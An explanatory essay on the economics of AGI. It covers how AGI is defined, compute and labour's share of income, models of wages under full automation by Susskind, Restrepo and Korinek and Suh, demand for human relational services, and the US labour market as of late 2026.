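# Human work and human control in an economy where AI does the research and production

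## What would change if AI systems could do all research and production?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform all economically useful tasks, including nursing patients, running a steelworks and designing the next AI system. Every economy so far has depended on human labour. When machines took over particular tasks, people moved to others that machines could not do. AGI would leave no such tasks, and it is disputed whether people would still find paid work. It is also unclear who would decide what the machines produce, notice their mistakes and answer for any harm.

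### Definitions of AGI

Economists differ on how capable AI must be to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Daniel Susskind defines AGI as machines able to perform all economically useful tasks more productively than people. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) uses a less demanding definition, under which AGI arrives once a finite amount of computing can replicate what people do in every kind of work in the economy. The machines may still be slow or very expensive. A system that took a month to fix a leak that a plumber fixes in an afternoon could count towards AGI for Restrepo but not for Susskind.

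Both definitions cover manual as well as mental work. Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machinery a physical task requires. He also assumes, more boldly, that in therapy, nursing and other work where people value human contact, enough computing can make up for any shortfall. He imagines a system as skilled as the world's best therapists, available at any hour and never tired. This assumption is partly about what patients want, and anyone who rejects it will think that α stays infinite for some work.

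Outside economics, AGI is also defined in other ways. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts published definitions by what they measure: performance on tasks, replacement of labour, breadth and depth of capability, similarity to the mental profile of an educated adult, or efficiency in learning new skills. The same system can meet one definition and fail another. The paper used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held up only under the performance-based definitions. It could not be settled under the economic ones because evidence that AI had replaced labour was lacking.

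### Compute and the labour share

Compute is the computing capacity used to run AI systems. Economic models treat it as a scarce input, much like labour, because an economy has a limited number of chips at any given time and a chip working on one task is unavailable for another. Compute is often measured in flops, or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) per second. Estimates collected by Restrepo put the combined capacity of the world's computers at about 10¹⁵ flops in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and 10²¹ in 2023. He puts a single human brain at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On those numbers, the computers of 2023 matched between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains, far fewer than the world's eight billion people. The comparison is crude, since a computer may need far more or far less arithmetic than a brain for the same task, but it shows why people could know how to automate everything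 and still lack the compute to do so.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest goes to the owners of capital, meaning land, buildings, machines and compute. Wages can rise while the labour share falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60. If output grows to 1,000 and total wages to 80, workers are a third better off, but their share has dropped from 60 per cent to 8. Restrepo's model leads to an extreme version of this outcome, in which the labour share approaches zero.

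### Jobs, tasks and the cost of automation

A job is a bundle of tasks. A pharmacist counts tablets, looks for dangerous combinations of drugs, orders stock, trains assistants and explains to a worried customer how to take an antibiotic. Software may take over the search for dangerous combinations but none of the other tasks. The job then changes, and whether the pharmacy employs more or fewer pharmacists depends on what happens to the remaining tasks and to demand for them.

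*The Agentic Economy* (2026) traces the study of automation by task, rather than by occupation, to the economists Autor, Levy and Murnane in 2003. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn showed in 2016 that estimates built up from tasks often imply a lower risk of automation than estimates for whole occupations, because a job that looks exposed may include tasks that a machine cannot yet do. AGI would remove that protection, because by definition no such tasks would remain. In older expert surveys that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers was 2047, but the full automation of labour did not reach a 50% chance until 2116. The 69-year gap is odd, since a job consists of its tasks. The surveys predate the advances of 2025 and 2026, so the dates themselves are of little use now.

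Part of such a gap could be real, because a firm does not automate a task merely because it can. Susskind gives the example of laundry: robots exist that fold it more productively than people, but a cleaner costs so much less that few would buy the robot. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the condition formally. An AI agent, meaning a system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little instruction along the way, takes over task i only when

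c_A(i) < w,

where c_A(i) is the cost of having the agent do the task and w is the wage that a person would receive for it. Average hourly pay in the US private sector was $38.10 in November 2026, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which reproduces official data. If a task takes a person an hour at that wage, an agent that does it equally well for $30 gets the work and an agent that costs $50 does not.

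Both sides of the inequality can change. Cheaper chips and better algorithms lower the cost of the agent, while a worker who accepts less pay lowers the cost the agent has to beat, and so may keep the task. Restrepo adds that the true cost of using compute is whatever else it could have produced. An economy with AGI might therefore leave ordinary work to people because its data centres were being used for something more valuable. So AGI in Restrepo's sense does not by itself determine which tasks people would lose, or when.

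### Four roles in production

A pharmacist who mixes an ointment for a customer decides what should go into it, mixes it, checks the result and is responsible if the customer's skin blisters. Automation can separate these four roles: directing the work, doing it, checking it and answering for it.

If AI systems could do all research and production, they could design, test and manufacture a new medicine for kidney disease. Agents would read the scientific literature, pick a protein to block, design a molecule and make it in a robotic laboratory. Other agents would plan the clinical trial, analyse the data and run the factory. Patients would still have to take the drug during the trial, but people would no longer do any of the research or production work.

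Directing the project is a separate role from doing the work. Somebody chose kidney disease over malaria, set the budget and decided how much risk of liver damage the benefit would justify. Somebody can also stop the project. An AI system could draft all of these decisions, and a company's board might approve each draft without reading it. The board would then direct the project only formally. Whether people actually direct it depends on whether they can and do choose differently from what the system proposes.

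*Checking* means establishing that the medicine does what the agents report. The trial data must be genuine, the analysis must answer the right question, and each tablet must contain the dose on its label. Machines can do much of this too, but someone must then have grounds for trusting them. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* sets a separate condition for checking, c_H(i) < B, which means that a task is worth checking only if the cost of a human expert's check is below B, the budget somebody is willing to spend on it. A task can meet the condition for automation but fail this one. For example, agents might design the kidney drug cheaply in a week, while a side effect that appears after ten years of use remains slow and expensive to detect.

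*Answering for it* begins when something goes wrong. If the drug injures patients, they will want an explanation and compensation, and a court may want to know who approved the release. However much compute is available, this role requires a person or company that the injured can reach and that has something to lose, such as money, a licence or, for a person, liberty.

Different people can fill the roles that remain. A regulator may check a drug without having directed its development. A doctor who signs off on a batch with no means of examining it is responsible for a drug they haven't checked. That arrangement is bad for the doctor but attractive to a company that wants a human name on the form.

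### Three reasons why tasks might stay with people

Susskind gives three reasons why people might keep some tasks even after machines have become better at all of them.

- Cost: since machines are scarce, it can be efficient to use them where their lead over people is greatest and to leave other tasks to people.
- Preference: customers may want a person to have done something, as spectators still want to watch human chess players long after computers overtook them.
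- Morality: people may believe that a human being ought to make certain decisions, such as a criminal sentence, even if a machine would decide as well or better.

Cost and preference mostly concern who does the work. The moral reason has more to do with who directs the work and who is accountable for it, and it could still apply in an economy where hardly anyone is employed.

### The position in December 2026

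No economy has yet had AGI in either Susskind's or Restrepo's sense, so nobody has observed its effects on work. Claims about a post-AGI economy rest on models, experiments with present systems and analogies with earlier technology.

Present systems are nonetheless advancing fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, tracks a measure called the 50 per cent time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes this as the time people need for software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would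 grow tenfold in a year. However, a tenfold increase does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

AI has improved most at tasks where a computer can check the answer automatically, such as coding and mathematics. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding which test is worth building is close to directing research, and grading an argument is a form of checking, so these results suggest that AI is further along in doing work than in directing or checking it. AI also falls short at some ordinary office work. Hong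 (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the test. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

Mass unemployment has not appeared in the United States. Payroll employment fell by 6,000 in November and the unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation News Release* (2026). Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reports that analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 jobs, and that unemployment fell only because people left the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year. Economists interpreted the figures in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report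 "awesomely strong" because he thought employers had run out of people to hire, whereas CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) cites high interest rates and inflation as the pressure on hiring. One month of payroll data cannot separate the effect of AI from these other factors.

Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs tried to count that effect directly and found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country with 6.9 million unemployed. The count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that firms chose not to refill. It also relies on companies' own explanations, and a firm may blame AI because it sounds better than weak sales. The monthly numbers also vary widely. A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger,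 Gray & Christmas reached a record 38,579 in May 2026 and fell to 1,265 in October.

Using modelling that does not rely on company announcements, Goldman estimated that affected industries were losing a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. It sees the losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, and unemployment among young technology workers is now higher than in the industry as a whole. AI has also created construction jobs. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres has been 319,000 jobs above trend since 2022, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished. Only a quarter of US establishments use AI, and another 28.2 per cent expect to do so within six months.

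## If machines can do every task better, why would anyone still be paid?

Even if a machine is better than people at everything, using it for one task means giving up what it could produce at another. David Ricardo, a British economist of the early nineteenth century, used this kind of reasoning to explain why a country that is worse at making every product can still gain from trade. It also shows why people could find work alongside superior machines. In economists' models, the pay for that work ranges from nothing to more than people earned before AGI.

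### Comparative advantage

Suppose a hospital has 10 hours of machine time and 10 hours of human work each day. In an hour, a machine can read 60 scans or clean 6 rooms, while a person can read 1 scan or clean 2 rooms. The machine is better at both tasks. But in the time it takes to clean a room, the machine could read 10 scans, while a person could read only half a scan in the time they take to clean one. The person gives up fewer scans per room and so has the comparative advantage in cleaning.

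If the machines clean the 20 rooms the hospital needs, the cleaning takes 3 hours and 20 minutes of machine time. The machines read 400 scans in the time that remains, and the people read 10. If people clean the rooms instead, the machines read 600 scans. The hospital therefore gains 190 scans a day by having people clean, even though they clean at a third of the machines' speed.

An hour of human cleaning saves 20 minutes of machine time. If machines rent for $60 an hour, the hospital will pay a cleaner up to $20 an hour. If the rent falls to $6, it will pay at most $2. People still have the comparative advantage in cleaning, because the trade-off between scans and rooms has not changed, but they may no longer be able to live on the pay, depending on prices. If machines have also made food and housing ten times cheaper, $2 buys as much of them as $20 used to. If housing costs have not fallen,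 the cleaner can't afford a place to live, even with a job.

### When wages fall

In one early model, people always keep a comparative advantage in some tasks, but their wages still fall to zero. *A Model of Technological Unemployment* (Susskind, 2017) assumes that making any product takes two tasks. Ordinary equipment, or "traditional capital", does one. Either a person or a machine that can replace them, called "advanced capital", does the other. Susskind ranks these second tasks from simple to complex and assumes that people are relatively better at the complex ones. Machines therefore do every task below some cut-off, and people do the rest. As machines improve and multiply, the cut-off rises and people crowd into a shrinking range of tasks.

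At the cut-off, a worker and a machine cost the same for the same amount of work, so

w = r_A × a_H / a_A,

where w is the wage, r_A is the rent on a machine, and a_H and a_A are the amounts of the task that a worker and a machine can do. In the long run r_A settles at a constant level while a_A keeps growing, which drives w towards zero.

The gains go to the owners of capital. Advanced capital receives a rising share of income as it takes over more tasks, while traditional capital keeps a fixed share of a growing total. Every producer needs some traditional capital, but Susskind assumes that its stock never grows, so its rent rises without limit as the machines improve. If people could build more traditional capital whenever its rent rose, the rent would level off and wages would not fall to zero. Susskind also simulated wages falling to zero, but he notes that the simulation does not work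 for every choice of parameters.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, let people accumulate every kind of capital and asked when wages would rise and when they would collapse. In their model, tasks differ in how much computation a machine needs to do them. Capital can do all the tasks below a frontier, which rises over time, and only people can do those above it. Output requires every task, so plentiful capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Labour earns more than capital as long as

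K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ),

where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour and Φ is the fraction of tasks that capital can do. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this holds until capital can do 10/11 of all tasks, or about 91 per cent. Beyond that point so little exclusively human work remains that some people must compete with capital directly, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital. This is what Korinek and Suh mean by a collapse in wages. Pay falls a long way but does not reach zero.

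Wages start to fall before the threshold. In one illustration, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until capital can do roughly 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent. A long period of rising pay during automation is therefore weak evidence that pay will keep rising.

That illustration holds the amount of capital fixed. When people save and invest, wages depend on how fast capital accumulates relative to automation. If machines can never do some tasks, then with the parameter values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, the outcome depends on how quickly the share of tasks left to people shrinks. If it shrinks by less than about 9 per cent a year, faster automation raises wage growth. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 per cent, wages collapse. These percentages depend on assumed rates of saving and productivity,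 so they are not forecasts. If the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit, as the finite capacity of the brain suggests, machines eventually do all of them and wages collapse however much people save.

Korinek and Suh simulated four cases:

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Keep rising, with output growing about 2% a year |
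| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many disappear quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages recover in the last case because capital eventually becomes plentiful enough to make labour scarce again. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek attributes the differences between the cases to how complex human tasks are and how fast AI progresses. METR's measurements are relevant to the speed of progress, but nobody has measured how complex the most complex human task is.

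### Restrepo's model of production

Restrepo leaves that question aside by assuming that AGI arrives, and then works out what people would earn. He describes the amount of any kind of work done in the economy as

X = L + Q/α,

where L is the human labour devoted to it, Q is the compute devoted to it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. If α is 10, three workers and 50 units of compute together do 3 + 50/10 = 8 units of work. If α is infinite, compute contributes nothing and only people can do the job. Under AGI, α is finite for every kind of work. Restrepo also assumes that the total supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

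Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work* must expand, or become ever more valuable, for output to keep growing. His examples include producing food and energy, moving goods, advancing science and defending a country. *Supplementary work* can stay fixed while output grows without limit, and its price does not rise sharply. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support, judging court cases and academic economics as examples.

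He presents these lists as illustrations, and some entries are debatable. Judging, for example, could be a bottleneck if an economy a thousand times larger had a thousand times as many contracts to argue over and its courts stayed the same size.

Machines eventually take on every bottleneck. Suppose that only people grew food while machines did everything else. As compute expanded, the output of everything else would increase, but a fixed number of farmers would still produce roughly the same harvest, so an extra tonne of wheat would become more and more valuable. At some point, using compute to grow wheat would create more value than using it for anything else, and the economy would gain by putting machines to work in the fields. The farmers could keep farming alongside the machines.

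This result seems to contradict Ricardo, since comparative advantage appears to leave some work for people. Restrepo replies that Ricardo's original example, with two countries and two goods, implies only that at least one country specialises. A much larger country may produce both goods, and its costs then determine their relative price. The same happens in the hospital if machine time grows from 10 hours a day to 1,000 and the number of rooms from 20 to 600. People still specialise in cleaning but can clean only 20 rooms, so the machines clean the other 580 in about 97 hours and spend the rest of their time on scans. A clean room is now worth ten minutes of machine time, even when a person cleans it.

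### Why pay stays flat while the economy grows

Once machines can do the same work as people, a worker's wage equals the cost of the compute needed to replace them. An employer won't pay more, because it could use compute instead, and competition with other employers keeps it from paying less. People who can do several tasks earn the most from the one where replacing them would take the most compute, so Restrepo values their skill by that task.

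Suppose ten workers can each do the work of 10 units of compute, and a unit of compute earns $3. Each worker is then paid $30, or $300 for the group. If the economy has 1,000 other units of compute, these earn $3,000, and the workers receive about 9 per cent of the $3,300 total. If the other compute grows to 1,000,000 units, the workers still earn $30 each, but their share of the $3,000,300 total falls to 0.01 per cent, and the rest goes to the owners of the compute.

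Restrepo compares human brainpower with future compute to suggest how small labour's share of income could become. Eight billion brains at 10¹⁸ flops each would amount to about 10²⁸ flops. One speculative estimate of the compute an economy could eventually have is 10⁵⁴ flops. At anything near that scale, the labour share would be too small to show up in national accounts.

The example holds the price of compute at $3 even though the quantity of compute has grown a thousandfold. Restrepo can keep the price fixed because he assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every kind of work doubles output. Extra compute spread across all bottlenecks is then as useful as the compute before it. The value of extra compute may fall during the transition, but it levels off above zero.

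So far, the price of computation has mostly fallen. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Phil Trammell described Moore's law pessimistically as the value of computation halving every 18 months because people run out of uses for it. Patel pointed out that an H100, a widely used AI chip, now costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though newer chips are better. The same chip can do more valuable work now because AI models have become more capable. This is some evidence that the value of compute need not fall forever, but demand for AI was booming and chips were in short supply during that period.

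Workers have long received roughly 60 per cent of national income, through many waves of automation. Trammell does not find this reassuring, because in his view nobody has yet automated any product completely. Even in the US computer and electronics industry, capital's share is only about 50 per cent after counting the labour used to make machines and parts further back in the supply chain. If whole supply chains were automated, he thinks the overall labour share could rise or fall, since people who had all the machine-made goods they wanted might spend the rest of their money on services from other people. He expects it to fall, because new machine-made products keep appearing.

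Some people could keep their present jobs in supplementary work, but their pay would be limited. Restrepo shows that workers in jobs that are never automated earn less than the compute needed to replace them would cost. So many people are available for this work that their pay is too low to make automation worthwhile. A hotel receptionist might keep a job at $20 an hour because replacing them would take $30 of compute, but their pay could not rise above that $30. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo as arguing that most human work won't be automated, but he only calls it a "possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated.

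### The argument that total wages cannot fall

Restrepo argues that the sum of all wages after AGI is at least as high as before it. He imagines a zone where people work without AGI. Suppose that before AGI 1,000 workers earned $20 an hour each, and a representative group of ten moves into the zone. Using the old methods, they would produce $200 an hour. The rest of the economy would lose their contribution, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If AGI had pushed their combined wages down to $150 an hour, moving them would raise total output by $50 an hour. But a competitive economy already arranges production efficiently, so no such gain can exist. The ten workers must therefore be earning at least $200 an hour in total.

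The argument is about total wages, so some people could still earn less. A surgeon's pay could fall by $200 an hour while twenty cleaners each gained $10. Restrepo also compares an AGI economy with one that has no compute at all, but people today already work with computers and may earn more because of them. In *Discussion*, a response to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that moving from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers. They cite research by Autor and Thompson that found wages have tended to fall when automation removed the most expert parts of a job.

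The proof also depends on competition. If a few companies owned most of the compute, they might be able to pay workers less than their contribution was worth. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI could turn their wealth into political power and change how income is distributed. Workers would then need the legal right and the means to set up a no-AGI zone, not just the theoretical option.

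The proof also depends on constant returns to scale, because the zone must reproduce the old economy in miniature. Ten people cannot run a power grid or a vaccine factory, and even a million might struggle to make modern computer chips. If production becomes less efficient at a small scale, the zone produces less than the proof requires. Thompson and colleagues add that Restrepo's equation for output also represents what consumers want, and consumers do not just buy more of everything as they grow richer. They shift their spending towards things such as healthcare and education, stop wanting more of some goods, and compete for others that only a few can have, such as a house with the best view in town.

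The most serious difficulty is competition for land and energy. Suppose a farmer in the zone grows food worth $25 an hour, pays $5 in rent and keeps $20. If data centres bid the rent up to $24, the farmer keeps $1. The old methods still work, but nobody can make a living from them. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails in this case, but responds that AGI would help to expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that wages and land rents added together would still rise. A tenant doesn't receive the rents, however, and could lose income even if that total rose.

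Korinek and Suh reached a gloomier conclusion about the same problem. They added a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that received 10 per cent of income in their business-as-usual scenario. Wages peaked after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour earned no more than capital, even though people never ran out of tasks that only they could do. The fixed stock of traditional capital has a similar effect in Susskind's model. Future wages therefore depend heavily on whether people need something to work or live that machines also need and nobody can make more of. Several natural resources might fit that description, but it is unclear how much their scarcity would hold down wages once machines were good at finding substitutes.

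### A gradual or a sudden transition

Even if wages end up where Restrepo predicts, the transition could be smooth or rough. He compares two extreme cases, assuming in both that all work is a bottleneck.

If AI methods exist for a worker's tasks but compute is scarce, machines first take over the tasks that need the least compute. An accountant might lose bookkeeping, then routine audits, and spend more time negotiating with the tax authorities. Accountants' pay dips as they move out of each task and recovers once they have left it, but wages across the economy rise throughout.

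In the second case, compute is plentiful but nobody knows how to automate a task. When somebody finds a method, firms switch immediately, and both total wages and the pay of the people who did that task can jump up or down. The last task to be automated is the most dangerous for workers because they have no other task to move to. Suppose that task is negotiating, and a negotiator earns $100 an hour because no machine can do it. If the compute to replace an hour of that work costs $30, the negotiator's wage drops to $30 on the day a method appears.

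Thompson and colleagues expect a lack of compute to hold back the automation of some tasks and a lack of methods to hold back others. They give several reasons why compute could be the constraint, including a fall in the annual improvement in microprocessor performance from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. They also cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision can already do, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if automation costs halved every year.

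Thompson and colleagues also suggested that AI could need many orders of magnitude more compute to close gaps like the one on ARC-AGI-2, a test of applying unfamiliar rules. In August 2025 the best AI score on it was 16 per cent, against an average of 62 per cent for people. Later models have scored well above 16 per cent. Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023 algorithmic improvements to language models were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while hardware became only 45 times more efficient. For people whose work resembles such tests, a sudden transition looks more likely than it did in 2025.

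### Physical work

Plumbers and care workers may have longer. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that machines often find hard what people find easy, such as walking over rough ground or handling unfamiliar objects. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, argues that this could keep the labour share above zero. If at least one essential physical task has an infinite α, people must always do it. In his version of the economy, output is

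Y = C^(1−β) × P^β,

where C is mental work, P is physical work and β measures the importance of physical work. However much compute is added to C, workers keep a share β of all income. If β is 0.5, they keep half.

Bara presents this as a correction to an assumption that every task costs the same to automate, but Restrepo already allows α to differ between tasks. The result changes only if α is infinite or compute is permanently limited. An infinite α contradicts Restrepo's definition of AGI, so Bara is describing an economy that never quite reaches AGI. A limit on compute could also leave physical work to people, but in Restrepo's model it would eventually stop economic growth too.

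If automating physical work is possible but takes a very large amount of computation, people will be paid for longer, but not permanently. In Bara's numerical example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as replacing an hour of mental work, and compute grows by about 22 per cent a year. Machines can do all the mental work after 11.5 years, and labour's share of income settles at one half. After about 92 years they can do the physical work too, and by year 100 labour's share is zero.

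The dates in this example are unreliable. Bara starts with 10²² operations a year, which is roughly what the world's AI chips can do in a second. Correcting that alone would bring the automation of physical work forward from year 92 to about year 6. But the example also has only about 500,000 full-time workers, and a realistic workforce would push the date back by decades. The example shows how a large gap in computing requirements could delay the automation of manual work for a long time, but it can't be used to estimate how long that would be.

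### Jobs with one-tenth left

Until machines can do every task, the parts of a job that remain may become more valuable. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that if AI automated 90 per cent of a job, everyone would do the other 10 per cent. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans asks when that would make jobs better and when it would mean fewer jobs.

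Part of Gans's answer comes from the O-ring model, which Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. When every task is essential, one bad component can ruin the whole product, and good work on one task raises the value of good work on the others. Gans and Avi Goldfarb applied this idea to workers who divide limited time between several essential tasks.

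Suppose a lawyer spends four hours on documents and four on strategy. The quality of each task is the fraction of an eight-hour day spent on it, and the case is worth $1,000 multiplied by both qualities, or 0.5 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $250. Software then takes over the documents and does them at the same quality of 0.5. The lawyer can now spend all eight hours on strategy, which raises its quality to 1 and the value of the case to $500. Automating half the job has made the lawyer twice as productive, an effect Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism.

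Whether automation leads to more jobs depends partly on demand. If each lawyer can handle ten times as many cases but clients bring only twice as many, four out of five lawyers are no longer needed. Pay depends partly on which tasks are automated. An accounting clerk who no longer does routine bookkeeping is left with harder problems that fewer people can solve, so wages may rise while employment falls. If software takes over the hardest part of a job instead, more people can do what remains, so wages may fall while employment rises.

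The focus mechanism applies only to partial automation, because it needs an essential task that only a person can do. In the example, if software could also plan the strategy, the lawyer's extra time would have no special value. Gans warns that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is credible, because the worker may contribute more while the employer's alternative to the worker also improves. In Restrepo's terms, the lawyer is earning the high wage that comes just before machines learn the last task. Higher pay for the remaining tenth of a job would therefore not show that the tenth was safe, and it would give AI companies a stronger reason to automate it.

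## Which work would people pay more to have done by a person?

The cost of replacing a worker with compute limits the worker's pay only if customers accept the replacement. Someone who buys a ticket to a piano recital may not want a machine on stage at any price, even one that plays better than the pianist. Customers like this could keep some people in paid work after AGI. How many jobs they would support depends on which work they want a person to do and how much extra they would pay for it.

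### Art, achievement and empathy

Susskind divides the reasons for preferring a person's work into aesthetics, achievement and empathy. Aesthetic reasons concern the work's origin. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling partly because a man painted it, and listeners to the fourth movement of Mahler's Fifth Symphony may think of his feelings for his wife, Alma, for whom he wrote it. The same notes composed by a machine would lack that history. Ponce de Leon and White ran five studies in which people saw identical artworks or poems with different labels. Those who believed AI had made the work felt less awe and empathy, according to Columbia Business School's *Why AI Art Leaves Us Unimpressed*.

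Susskind's main example for achievement is chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who had wondered whether professional tournaments would survive such a defeat. Kasparov then promoted "centaur chess", in which a person and a computer team up, because he believed the team would beat a computer playing alone. But in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero trained against itself for a day and then played a hundred games against the best existing chess program without losing one, and it is no longer clear that a human partner adds anything. Yet by the end of 2022 chess was more popular than it had been since Bobby Fischer played Boris Spassky in 1972. Spectators enjoy seeing how far a human mind can go, much as they would rather watch the fastest sprinters than watch two robots race.

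Chess shows that demand for human performance can persist even after machines outplay every human. But it is weak evidence about employment, because millions of people can watch the same two players, so even a much larger audience would not require more grandmasters.

Empathy could support more jobs, since a nurse can comfort only a few patients at a time. Susskind distinguishes between understanding a feeling and sharing it. Software can already do some of the understanding, and some systems are better than people at telling a genuine smile from a polite one. To share a feeling, a machine would have to feel something, and he sees no progress towards that. A dying patient might want somebody to feel for them as well as relieve their pain.

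Susskind also thinks that professionals exaggerate how much their clients want empathy. Many shoppers gave up friendly cashiers for automated checkouts, and many taxpayers replaced their accountants with software, because they only wanted to pay for their shopping or file their return. Hiring a person also doesn't guarantee empathy, since a therapist seeing the eighth client of the day may feel very little, and the client may never know.

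The preference for human work can also weaken. Few people would insist on a human doctor however much better the machine became. A patient might accept a slightly higher risk of a missed cancer in order to talk to a person, but not a one-in-ten risk. Susskind adds that people could develop a taste for machine-made art, and admire a piece of music because it drew on more human experience than any one composer could have.

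### Why richer people might buy more human services

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that AGI would increase demand for human work. He uses the term *relational sector* for goods and services whose value depends partly on a person having provided them. It includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as art and craft. He told Patel that a doctor could belong to it even if AI did the paperwork and most other tasks, as long as patients would pay more to have a person deliver the diagnosis and support them.

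Imas contrasts these services with commodities, meaning products whose buyers don't care who made them. As AI makes commodities cheaper, people's real incomes rise. Imas expects demand for relational services to grow faster than income, which economists call a high income elasticity.

Suppose a household spends $80 a week on commodities and $20 on relational services such as piano lessons. Commodity prices then fall by 75 per cent. The same commodities would now cost $20, but the household buys twice as much and spends $40. That leaves $60 for services, three times as much as before. The household could pay for three times as many lessons or for the same number at three times the price, depending on how many piano teachers there are.

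The example assumes that the household has $100 to spend. If its income came from making commodities and AI took over that work, it might have to give up the lessons. Imas says his argument works best for rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for the change. Countries that depend on selling commodities to richer ones could lose their main source of income.

History offers some support. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do now. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and workers moved into factories and later into services. Imas relies on a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who estimated that rising incomes explain more than 75 per cent of such shifts between sectors and changes in relative prices only about a quarter. He also cites US data from 2022, when the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much in total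 as the poorest fifth, with a wider gap for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

These categories are only a rough guide to the demand for human workers. Education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans, but many of them have their jobs because no machine can yet do the work. A nursing home that employs people to lift its residents might buy robots as soon as good ones were available, and some residents might find a robot less embarrassing.

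Trammell expects new machine-made products to draw spending away from human services, and he bases this partly on history. In his reply to Imas, he wrote that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and that people today are hundreds of times richer than they were then. Yet performers still receive almost none of what people spend. In the interview with Patel, Trammell imagined a Mongolian of the distant past predicting that his descendants would soon have all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers.

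The same thing could happen to the piano teacher. If companies invent new machine-made products and the household spends $50 of its spare $60 on them, it has only $10 left for services, half of what it spent on services at the start. Trammell therefore thinks it is a mistake to predict future spending from what the rich buy today, since they can only choose from today's products.

Imas replies that performers are the wrong comparison and that care and education matter more. He accepts that labour's share of total income may fall even as spending shifts towards relational services, but he expects it to stay well above zero because people keep wanting these services as they grow richer. Trammell's objection applies to that prediction too, if new products appear quickly enough. Neither economist can settle the matter with data because, as Imas told Patel, nobody has measured how demand for human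 services responds to prices.

### Exclusive T-shirts and art prints

Imas has a less flattering explanation for why rich people would keep buying human work. People enjoy having what others want and cannot get, and no amount of production can give everyone that pleasure. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, describe the value of an object to its buyer as

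v + s × (u − v),

where v is what the object is worth to the buyer for its own sake, u is what it is worth to the keenest person who cannot have it, and s is the strength of the buyer's desire to have what others can't. The second part counts only when u is larger than v. If a T-shirt is worth $4 to the buyer and $10 to somebody who has no chance to buy it, and s is 0.5, the buyer will pay $7.

They tested the idea on 118 people in a laboratory, using a T-shirt that was not available anywhere else. Participants wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter then drew a price at random. Anyone who had bid more than that price bought the shirt at the price drawn. This gives people a reason to bid honestly, because bidding too low may lose them a shirt they want and bidding too high may make them overpay. In some sessions the experimenter first rolled a die to bar a few people from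 bidding. The rest bid nearly 50 per cent more than people in sessions without exclusion, and their median bid was $5 rather than $2.50.

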